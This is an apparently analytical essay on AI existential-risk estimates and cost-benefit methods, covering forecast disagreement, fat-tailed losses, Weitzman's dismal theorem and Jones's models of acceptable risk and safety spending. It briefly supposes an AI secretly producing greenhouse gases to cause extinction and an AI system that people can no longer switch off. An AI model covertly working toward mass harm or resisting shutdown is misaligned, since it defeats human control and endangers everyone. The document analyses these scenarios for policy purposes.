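Estimates differ partly because they cover different events and deadlines, but people also disagree when both are the same. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, FRI brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower.

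The choice of respondents matters too. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5 percent to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Individual estimates range even more widely, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists some from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The figure that caught the public's attention in September 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians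 obsolete?*

Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent, the same as the researchers', and their answers varied far less. Kauk warns that the models probably repeat published surveys in their training data, so their answers don't independently confirm the researchers' estimate.

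### How the spread affects the total

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a safety rule would cost $50 billion and cut the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth. The rows of this table differ only in the starting probability.

| Probability without the rule | Expected loss | Benefit of the rule | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $10 billion | −$40 billion |
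| 1% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | +$50 billion |
| 10% | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | +$950 billion |

The rule fails at the lowest probability and passes easily at the highest. The three probabilities average 3.7 percent, but 90 percent of that average comes from the highest estimate. Using the AI Impacts mean instead of the median would raise the expected loss from $10 trillion to $18.3 trillion.

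A more precise probability would not always change the decision. A comment on Hanania's article argues that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar policies, and the rule in this example passes the cost-benefit test at both. The analyst needs a more exact figure only if the plausible estimates fall on both sides of the probability at which benefits equal costs.

The benefit also depends on the assumption that the rule cuts the probability by a tenth, which most surveys don't ask about. A forecaster who says 2 percent may already be assuming that governments will regulate, in which case the estimate doesn't describe the baseline without regulation and can't show that regulation is unnecessary. The MIT researchers came closer to what an analyst needs, because they also asked for estimates under a scenario with practical safeguards. Qazinform's *What catastrophes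 could AI cause by 2030?* reports that the experts' estimates were lower for every risk in that scenario, but were still 12 percent for environmental harm and 11 percent for inequality and unemployment. These estimates concern safeguards in general, so an agency would still have to estimate the effect of its own rule.

### Three possible grounds for an estimate

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to be useful for policy. They republished their 2024 essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel, but they worry about governments that burden people because of a forecast. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, owes the developers who lose by it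 an explanation of where the probability came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think the probability could come from past frequency, a causal model or a forecaster's judgment.

Car insurers can predict a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents, and choosing a different comparison group changes the result only modestly. For extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

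A causal model can make up for a missing record of past events if the theory is good. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, as Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts. Nobody has comparable equations for how an AI system and the people around it will behave.

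The philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead broke the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities. He arrived at more than 10 percent, but reviewers who used the same steps got different results, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* Small disagreements about each step can produce a large difference in the final estimate. Six steps at 70 percent each give 12 percent, while six at 50 percent give 1.6 percent. Breaking the problem into steps helps people see where they disagree, but someone still has to estimate the probability of each step.

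That leaves forecasters' judgment, which deserves some trust if their earlier forecasts came true as often as they said they would. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tests forecasters by having them predict a well-defined event with a deadline, then waiting to see whether it happens. Harford notes that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die.

Very small probabilities are hard to test even for survivable events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, and another gives each a 0.1 percent chance. If none of them happens, the second forecaster looks better, but that result had a 5 percent chance even if the first was right. Distinguishing two estimates that change the expected loss tenfold would therefore take hundreds of comparable cases. A comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about an earlier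 FRI tournament, notes that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of low probabilities. Members of the public gave surprisingly different answers depending on the format they had to use.

FRI's AI forecasts partly answer this objection because the models also predict smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses, which may happen often enough for the forecasts to be scored. FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports that the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on a public test of forecasting. A good record on smaller disasters would justify taking a forecaster more seriously, but it would not show that the forecaster can accurately estimate how often a small disaster grows into a huge one.

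### What the criticism leaves standing

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, draws a conclusion close to Narayanan and Kapoor's from the disagreement among estimates. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she says that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless" and so we can learn little about the world from them. That is a good reason to distrust any one figure, including a very low one. But an agency that discards all the estimates implicitly treats the probability as zero, which has no better support than 10 percent.

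Narayanan and Kapoor themselves judge some dangers without a record or a theory. They point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, and expect readers to agree. Few people would consider an AI catastrophe as unlikely as that, if only because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build more capable AI, while nobody has observed aliens. Rough comparisons like this can help a government decide what to investigate first, even though they are too vague to multiply by $100 trillion.

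Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom, made a different criticism in 2026. They want analysts to examine the paths to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures, and they think the debate focuses too much on extinction and too little on smaller catastrophes. Their example is a 2025 RAND Corporation study, which ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. RAND did consider it plausible that an AI system could secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gases to cause extinction. The writers ask why a system able to take over that much industry could not also build more warheads.

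They are right that the two scenarios seem to assume different abilities, which a reader who saw only a final percentage would miss. But their claim that new risks usually turn out to look much like old ones is itself an estimate from past frequency. That estimate draws on technologies that people controlled, and the dispute is over whether people can control advanced AI.

### Probability ranges

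An analyst who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. She might have good grounds for putting a probability between 10 and 20 percent, but none for choosing a number within that range. If the range is 1.99 to 2 percent, she can treat the case as ordinary risk, but if it is 1 to 99 percent, she knows almost nothing about how likely the outcome is.

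She then calculates the total at both ends of her range. With a range from 1 to 10 percent, the $50 billion rule in the earlier example passes throughout, so she can recommend it without choosing a single probability. With a range from 0.1 to 10 percent, it fails at 0.1 percent and passes at 10 percent. She should report both results, because any average depends on how likely she considers each value in the range. If she treats every value as equally likely, the average is about 5 percent and the expected loss is $5 trillion. If she instead spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 1 percent as between 1 and 10 percent, the average is about 2 percent and the expected loss is about $2 trillion.

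The limits of a range need evidence too. The middle half of the AI Impacts answers, from 1 to 25 percent, describes how far researchers disagree and leaves out half of them, so it isn't a ready-made range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between FRI's experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, which single answers don't show.

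Still, an upper limit is often easier to justify than an exact probability. If RAND's count of warheads is right, the chance that nuclear war alone would kill everyone is close to zero, however likely an AI system is to start one. The count doesn't limit the chance of a war that kills hundreds of millions, so an analyst would need separate evidence to estimate that chance.

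## When extreme outcomes dominate the total

In the last example, the catastrophe that the $50 billion rule was meant to prevent would always cost $100 trillion. Real disasters come in many sizes, each with its own probability, and for some hazards the expected loss depends mostly on how large a disaster the analyst considers.

### Where the analyst stops

Suppose a hazard causes one loss a year, always of at least $1 billion, and the chance that the loss exceeds x billion dollars is 1/x. Half of all years then cost less than $2 billion, one year in ten costs more than $10 billion, and one in a thousand costs more than $1 trillion. If the analyst counts losses up to some largest size M and ignores anything bigger, the average yearly loss in billions of dollars is

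∫₁ᴹ x · (1/x²) dx = ln M

Here 1/x² is the probability density, which describes how likely losses near x are. Each tenfold increase in M raises its natural logarithm by 2.3, which adds $2.3 billion to the average. Losses of $10 billion to $100 billion are a tenth as likely as losses of $1 billion to $10 billion but ten times as large, so both ranges contribute the same amount.

The table compares this hazard with two others. For the first, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x². The second has a thin tail. Its chance of exceeding x is e^(1−x), which shrinks by almost two thirds with every extra billion dollars.

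| Largest loss counted | Average loss, 1/x hazard | Average loss, 1/x² hazard | Average loss, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $2.3 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $100 billion | $4.6 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $1 trillion | $6.9 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.2 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $100 trillion | $11.5 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |

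With the thin tail, all the losses above $10 billion add only about $1.4 million, so the analyst can safely stop there. With the 1/x hazard, no stopping point is safe, because a rule that would eliminate the hazard for $8 billion a year fails if she stops at $1 trillion and passes if she stops at $10 trillion. Fifty years of records probably wouldn't help her choose, because they have a 95 percent chance of containing no loss above $1 trillion.

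People's heights have a thin tail, and nobody has ever been nine feet tall. Changes in share prices have a fat tail. Phillips-Robins calculates that if monthly changes in the S&P 500 had followed a bell curve since 1871, the largest rise would have been around 16 percent, but it was 50.3 percent. Pandemics, wars and earthquakes also have fat tails.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus suggests a practical test in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He imagines officials deciding how far from a fault line people may build. They first plan for earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and arrive at 100 metres. Then they repeat the analysis for chances of 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, they can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best distance, which Nordhaus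 calls strong tail dominance.

Agencies tend to stop too early. In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) lists disasters whose likelihood officials misjudged, including terrorists flying airliners into buildings, a deep-water oil well blowout and a tsunami that caused reactor meltdowns. He notes that an official who has approved similar projects for years without an accident may come to treat the risk as negligible. He also warns against break-even analysis that considers only whether the harm will *probably* exceed the break-even point. In the 1/x example, the loss is below $8 billion in seven years out of eight.

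### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the analysis of climate change may have no safe stopping point either, and that more data can't guarantee one. He called this result the dismal theorem. He listed "runaway computer systems" among a handful of other hazards that might deserve the same treatment, although he thought climate change was far more pressing. The theorem rests on four assumptions.

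1. Future consumption is uncertain. The model has two dates, the present and a time about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting the damage from climate change. Weitzman works with the logarithm, Y = ln C. If Y is 0, consumption hasn't changed, and if Y is −4.6, it has fallen to 1 percent of today's level.
2. Relative risk aversion, η, is constant. The utility of consumption is U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), so the value of one extra unit is C^(−η). Weitzman suggests 2 as a plausible figure for η. An extra unit is then worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people living on 1 percent of today's level.
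3. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Y = μ + sZ, where Z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. People know the average, μ, but not the scale, s.
4. People learn about s from a limited number of observations, n. Before they see any, they give each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k), which makes large values unlikely but never impossible. A larger k means stronger prior knowledge.

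Weitzman then works out how much consumption people today would give up for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future. If β is a discount for impatience, the amount is

E[M] = β · E[C^(−η)] = β · E[e^(−ηY)]

If people knew s, and Z followed a bell curve, this would equal β · e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite but grows very quickly with s. With β = 1, μ = 0 and η = 2, it is about 7 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 66 million when s is 3. A one-in-a-million chance that s is 3 therefore adds about 66 to the average, roughly nine times the value when people know that s is 1.

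Because people don't know s, they have to average over every value it might have. That turns the bell curve into a distribution with fatter tails, Student's t, whose density is proportional to

[1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2)

where v is the variance of the observations. For outcomes far below the average, this density falls as a power of the distance from μ, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite, however many observations people have. Weitzman shows that neither the bell curve nor constant risk aversion is essential. The same thing happens with other distributions if the scale is unknown, as long as relative risk aversion stays above zero when consumption approaches zero.

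But "eventually" can mean only at absurdly low levels of consumption. Suppose k is 1, μ is 0, η is 2 and the observations typically differ from the average by 0.5. With three observations, the exponential begins to dominate when consumption falls below about 22 percent of today's level. With 19, it dominates only below about 0.0075 percent, far less than people need to avoid starving. The theorem therefore matters most in practice where people have little data and little theory, which is truer of an AI takeover than of climate change.

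### A cap tied to survival

Weitzman didn't believe that anyone should pay an infinite amount. To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption, D, below which society dies. He derived it from λ, a version of the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation, expressed as a multiple of consumption per person:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

The value of a statistical life, inferred from people's choices about small risks, is roughly 100 times consumption per person. With η = 2, a λ of 100 gives a minimum of about 1 percent of today's consumption, at which an extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much as it is today. Weitzman thought the figure for a civilisation was presumably much higher than 100. A λ of 1,000 gives a minimum of about 0.1 percent, at which an extra unit is worth about a million times as much as it is today.

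The choice of λ therefore has a huge effect on the result. If η is 2 and a catastrophe that ends civilisation has probability p, Weitzman's utility function implies that society should be willing to give up this share of its consumption to eliminate the risk:

w = pλ / (1 + pλ)

For a probability of 0.5 percent, the results are as follows.

| Value of survival (λ) | Share of consumption worth giving up |
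|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman gives the 83 percent figure. Economists can estimate λ for one person from the wages of dangerous jobs, but no market shows what people would pay for the survival of civilisation. Capping the loss removes the infinity, but the result then depends on a value the analyst can't measure.

Estimates of damage cause a similar problem. Climate models commonly multiply consumption by 1/(1 + γT²), where T is the warming in degrees and γ is a constant chosen to fit small temperature changes. Weitzman preferred e^(−γT²). If both curves give a 2 percent loss at 2.5°C, they are almost identical at 5°C. At 20°C, the first leaves 43 percent of consumption and the second 27 percent. At 30°C, they leave 25 percent and 5 percent. Data from small changes can't show which curve is right. Minor AI incidents are an equally poor guide to the damage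 from major ones.

Some legal scholars would not use cost-benefit analysis for such problems. Susan Rose-Ackerman of Yale compares it to the way a large company picks investments while assuming that the rest of the world will stay the same. Her paper *Putting Cost-Benefit Analysis in Its Place* therefore proposes using it only for policies with limited effects over the short to medium term, and deciding on other grounds about dangers that could be catastrophic and irreversible.

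*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009) makes the more moderate recommendation that economists publish calculations with many different assumptions about the extremes, accept any conclusion that holds under all of them, and admit when none does. This is better advice for an agency that has to decide, because some rules will pass even with a λ of 100.

### Nordhaus's replies

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that the theorem's conditions don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. One condition is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus considers an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. With that utility function, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Societies accept some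 tiny risks of extinction when preventing them would be ruinously expensive. This objection applies equally to AI, and Weitzman already concedes it by using a cap.

The tail also has to be fat enough. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^a. The expected value of an extra unit is then finite if a is greater than η. To estimate a, Nordhaus collected figures on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in about 11 percent of the ten-year periods, and from those declines Nordhaus estimated a at about 4.2. Using a round figure of 3 for a, Nordhaus concluded that η would have to be at least 4 to make the expected value infinite, which is more than people's behaviour normally suggests.

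The margin is narrower than he claims. He adds one to the exponent, which would be correct if the exponent described the probability density, but his estimates describe the chance of exceeding a given loss, so the threshold is the exponent itself. For declines of more than 70 percent he found an exponent of only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, which is not clearly above Weitzman's η of 2. The data are also a poor guide to AI. When one country's economy collapses, its people can still import food, receive aid or flee abroad, but they could do none of these things if every economy collapsed at once.

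The two economists also disagreed about how to combine scientific studies. Weitzman took 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Each gave a level of warming that had a 5 percent chance of being exceeded, and he averaged these to get 7°C. After allowing for methane and carbon dioxide that warming would release from soils and the seabed, he assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus objected that averaging exaggerates the extremes. In his example, one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000. Pooling the data gives a margin of error close to that of the larger study, but averaging the two margins gives one about 18 times as wide. Weitzman answered that most of the studies used rival models rather than repeating measurements with the same one, and that even a 2 percent chance would be disturbing.

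Forecasts about AI raise the same question. If forecasters are interpreting the same evidence with some error, pooling their answers should narrow the range. The two groups that FRI brought together, at 20 percent and 0.12 percent, seem more likely to be using rival models, so averaging their answers would hide most of the uncertainty.

Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would almost certainly cause less than about 12°C of warming, which would rule out an infinite expected loss. Weitzman replied that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the harm that a given temperature does. AI researchers lack even a limit like Nordhaus's, because they have no long record of what happens when machines become more capable than people.

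Nordhaus also objects that the theorem describes the expected value of consumption and includes no policy, and this objection applies fully to AI. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would not affect the choice between policies, however much they added to the expected loss. Likewise, the size of the worst outcome does not by itself justify a rule on AI. The rule must make that outcome less likely or less severe. Policies can have fat tails too. Weitzman raised this about nuclear power and about cooling the planet artificially, and it also applies to a pause in AI development if the pause lets a more reckless developer take the lead.

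According to Weitzman, Nordhaus's final defence was that people can wait, learn how bad the problem is and then change course. Weitzman thought this was wishful thinking because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long. By his figures, about 70 percent of any added amount remains after 10 years, 35 percent after a century and 20 percent after a thousand years.

How much time there is to learn from an AI failure and correct it depends on the kind of failure. A company can withdraw a faulty model within hours, which makes it much easier to correct than carbon dioxide emissions. But nobody can withdraw an engineered virus that has spread or an AI system that people can no longer switch off, and either might leave only days to learn.

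### Three later critics

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange (2014) argued that people should not give up everything they have, even if the first extra unit of future consumption has infinite value. Suppose people today can store a share t of their consumption, and it is certain to reach people in the future. Future consumption then can't fall below t. With η = 2 and no discounting, an extra unit is worth at most 1/t² to people in the future and 1/(1 − t)² to people today. When t is above a half, the unit is worth more to people today, so they should never store more than half of what they have, however fat the tail is.

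This is a good answer for a famine or an economic collapse, where stored grain would keep people alive. It doesn't work for extinction, because there would be no survivors to feed. A government worried about extinction is paying to make it less likely, so the formula with λ is more relevant. That formula also gives a finite answer, but it can be much closer to 100 percent.

In a 2011 symposium where Weitzman (2011) restated his case, Robert Pindyck of MIT argued that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has a limit, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. The justified spending depends on the whole distribution, and a thin-tailed risk can also justify drastic action. Weitzman's own 83 percent example supports Pindyck, because its only two outcomes are survival and the end of civilisation, and under Weitzman's definition any distribution with a limited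 range of outcomes has a thin tail.

Pindyck's point simplifies the analysis of AI. Most published forecasts give the probability of a single event, such as extinction, not a whole range of losses. An analyst can use those forecasts without knowing the shape of the tail. If the probability is 2 percent and λ is 100, society should be willing to give up two thirds of its consumption to eliminate the risk.

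Antony Millner (2013) examined the criticisms of the theorem. He thought slightly different versions of it could escape the objections about missing policies and thin tails, but that the objection to the utility function was sound. Economists had taken a function that works for ordinary changes in consumption and applied it to the end of the world. Replacing it requires deciding how bad a catastrophe is for society as a whole, and Millner showed that reasonable-looking rules for combining people's welfare can make a catastrophe infinitely bad even if it is only finitely bad for each person. He also noted that the usual welfare functions aren't designed for disasters that change the size of the population, and proposed one based on population ethics that gives catastrophes less weight in the total.

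Millner's reply may matter most for AI. People would still live on a very hot planet, and an economist could try to estimate their consumption. After extinction there is no consumption to put into the function, so the analyst has to choose a value for the loss directly. That choice raises the same dispute about whether future people count that arose with Arrhenius's theorem.

### Very large gains

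Unlike climate change, AI might have a good outcome comparable in size to its worst one. It could make people many times richer and cure most diseases. Whether gains of that size could justify a risk of extinction depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

Weitzman's utility function can also be used for gains. With η = 2 and λ = 100, the utility of consuming C times today's level is 101 − 1/C, and death has a utility of 0. Life at today's consumption therefore has a utility of 100. Doubling consumption raises that to 100.5, and multiplying consumption by a million raises it to just under 101. Because utility never reaches 101, even unlimited wealth would not justify a chance of extinction above 1 in 101, or just under 1 percent. If λ is 1,000, the limit is about 0.1 percent.

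With η = 1, the value Britain uses for discounting, the answer changes because utility becomes 100 + ln C, which has no upper limit. A 1 percent chance of extinction is then worth taking if AI would make people 2.7 times as rich, and a 10 percent chance if it would make them about 67,000 times as rich. Economists' estimates of η commonly range from about 1 to well above 2, so the evidence doesn't settle which answer is right. The economist Charles Jones's models of the same choice also include longer lives, which add to the gains without making each extra dollar worth less.

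An ordinary cost-benefit analysis is even more favourable to risky gains because it counts every dollar equally. Suppose an analyst values everything people care about at $1 quadrillion, and a policy has a 1 percent chance of destroying it all and a 99 percent chance of creating $20 trillion. The policy passes with an expected net benefit of almost $10 trillion. It would fail under Weitzman's function with η = 2 and a λ of 100 or more, however large the gains were.

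If gains and losses both have tails like the 1/x hazard, and dollars count equally at any scale, the expected gain and the expected loss are both infinite, so their difference is undefined. Counting gains up to $100 trillion and losses up to $10 trillion gives a positive total, and swapping those limits gives a negative one. An analyst should at least use the same limit for both.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

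In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. The mugger keeps raising the reward until its expected value exceeds the wallet's value, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Many people conclude that something must be wrong with a rule under which a tiny probability of vast stakes can determine the decision. Philosophers call such a rule fanatical.

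Phillips-Robins discusses a real case in which some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator had a minute chance of creating a strangelet, a clump of matter that could collapse the Earth into a very dense ball. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone might be a reason to ban accelerators. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the minimum cost of extinction at $600 trillion. At that figure, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction has an expected cost of $600, so justifying a ban would require either a much higher probability or a much higher cost of extinction.

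Phillips-Robins also offers a partial solution, which is that more extravagant claims are less likely to be true. Suppose someone claims that a policy will save x lives, and the analyst's confidence in the claim falls in proportion to 1/x². If the claimed number is ten times larger, the claim is a hundred times less credible, so the expected number of lives saved falls to a tenth. But if her confidence falls more slowly than 1/x, a larger claim still raises the expected number, and nothing guarantees that her confidence will fall faster than that.

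Refusing to be fanatical has drawbacks too. A policy with a 99 percent chance of saving ten lives seems better than one that is certain to save one life, and a 98 percent chance of saving a hundred seems better again. After 2,000 such steps, each multiplying the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99, the chance of success is about one in 500 million. Someone who accepts every step, and also accepts that the last option must be better than the first if each is better than the one before, has to choose this long shot over the certain rescue.

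Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), show that there are only three ways to respond, all of which they find hard to believe. The first, which they call recklessness, is to accept the long shot. The second, timidity, is to turn down, at some step, an arbitrarily large increase in the reward to avoid an arbitrarily small drop in the probability. The third is to deny that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

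Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless response in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022). One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on the total value of the world, so that each extra life adds less as the total nears the limit. But then the decision to take a gamble today can depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, because that affects how close the total is to the limit. Wilkinson thinks it absurd that someone should have to study Egyptology before deciding how to save lives. The objection is strong against a limit on the value of all history but weaker against an agency that counts only the effects of its own policy, although the agency then needs a reason for leaving everything else out.

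Weitzman's function with η = 2 and a cap is timid. Because it is bounded above and below, sufficiently small probabilities stop mattering. With a λ of 1,000, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction justifies giving up only about a millionth of consumption. A government that uses such a function can ignore the mugger, but it must accept that beyond some point, even an unlimited increase in the stakes will hardly change its decision.

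Current forecasts of AI catastrophe are well above the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Even the sceptical group in FRI's study put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, far above the risks that people routinely pay to reduce. The objection is more serious for a single rule, which might lower that chance by only one in a million. Such a cut would almost certainly save nobody. NHTSA's braking rule lowers each American's yearly risk of death by about the same amount, but it is almost certain to save hundreds of lives a year because the reduction is spread over more than 300 million people.

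## Published estimates of what preventing an AI catastrophe is worth

Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) was a forerunner of the published estimates for AI. It put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and applied that figure to the risk that a particle collider would create a strangelet. If the chance is one in ten million a year, the expected cost is $60 million a year, and the collider's yearly benefits would have to exceed its other costs by at least that much. The result depends almost entirely on the probability, which nobody could measure. The later calculations for AI have the same weakness, and they also depend on how well safety measures work and how much good AI might do.

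### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent but might kill everyone. If δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g the growth rate, people should keep running it as long as

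δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. With a 1 percent chance of extinction, another year of AI costs 6 percent of consumption and brings 10 percent, so it is worth running. With a 2 percent chance it costs 12 percent, and people should never switch it on.

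As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and v rises. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, they should stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is 1, v equals 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction along the way. If relative risk aversion is 2, v equals 7c − 1, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

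Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Either everyone dies at once, or growth is permanently faster and people may also live longer. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the value of the future is

U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate and 0.01 is the discount rate minus the birth rate. Without AI, m is 1 percent and g is 2 percent, so U is 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, U is about 342. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of surviving it, multiplied by 342, is more than 325, so the largest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, U rises to 458 and the limit to 29 percent.

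| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When relative risk aversion is 2, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk of catastrophe, because a year of life is already worth 6 units and can never be worth more than 7. The benefit of living longer has no such limit, and a lower death rate directly offsets the chance of dying in a catastrophe.

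The 7.1 percent limit is about seven times the limit that Weitzman's function gave for unlimited wealth, which was just under 1 percent. Weitzman's example valued survival at 100 times a year's consumption, while Jones compares a year of life with a year of consumption, and the gain lasts as long as people survive. The acceptable risk can therefore differ sevenfold between economists who assume the same relative risk aversion.

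Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up" and does not claim to settle whether AI development should stop. His models also leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. According to a notice from August 2025, a coding error had affected the table of best pauses, and pausing is best in some cases under the corrected code.

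### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks what share of GDP should go towards making it safer. According to Platypus Economics, Jones is now on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic but wrote the paper before the move.

Jones begins with a rough calculation. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He admits there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount.

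No amount of spending is likely to remove the whole risk, so the full model also has to assume how well spending works. Its main inputs are:

- a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of ten years if nobody spends anything on safety;
- half of that risk is removable, and no amount of money can remove the rest;
- spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part;
- by the time the danger arrives, the rest of an average person's life is worth about 120 years of consumption, after discounting.

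Eliminating all the removable risk is therefore worth 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 years of GDP. Jones calls this the willingness to pay, W. If ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates and T is the number of years before the danger arrives, his test for spending anything at all is roughly

ξ × T × W > 1

With the inputs above, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending easily satisfies the inequality. Jones's full solution is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one input at a time gives results from 5.9 percent, when only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5 percent, when he counts one future generation as large as the present one. In his 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third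 of the runs.

These shares seem much too high for the paper's own inputs. Ten years at 15.8 percent adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person, but this spending lowers each person's risk of death by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The problem appears to be a mismatch of units, because the March 2025 version counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but subtracts only one year's lost consumption. If the model subtracted all ten years' lost consumption, T would cancel out of the test, the left side would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero. The simulations use the same equation, so they overstate the best share too.

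This correction doesn't show that spending on AI safety is a waste. If the chance of extinction within ten years were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the corrected model would again give 15.8 percent of GDP. The assumption about effectiveness is also very pessimistic for small budgets. It implies that the first $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, although the cheapest and most useful measures would presumably come first.

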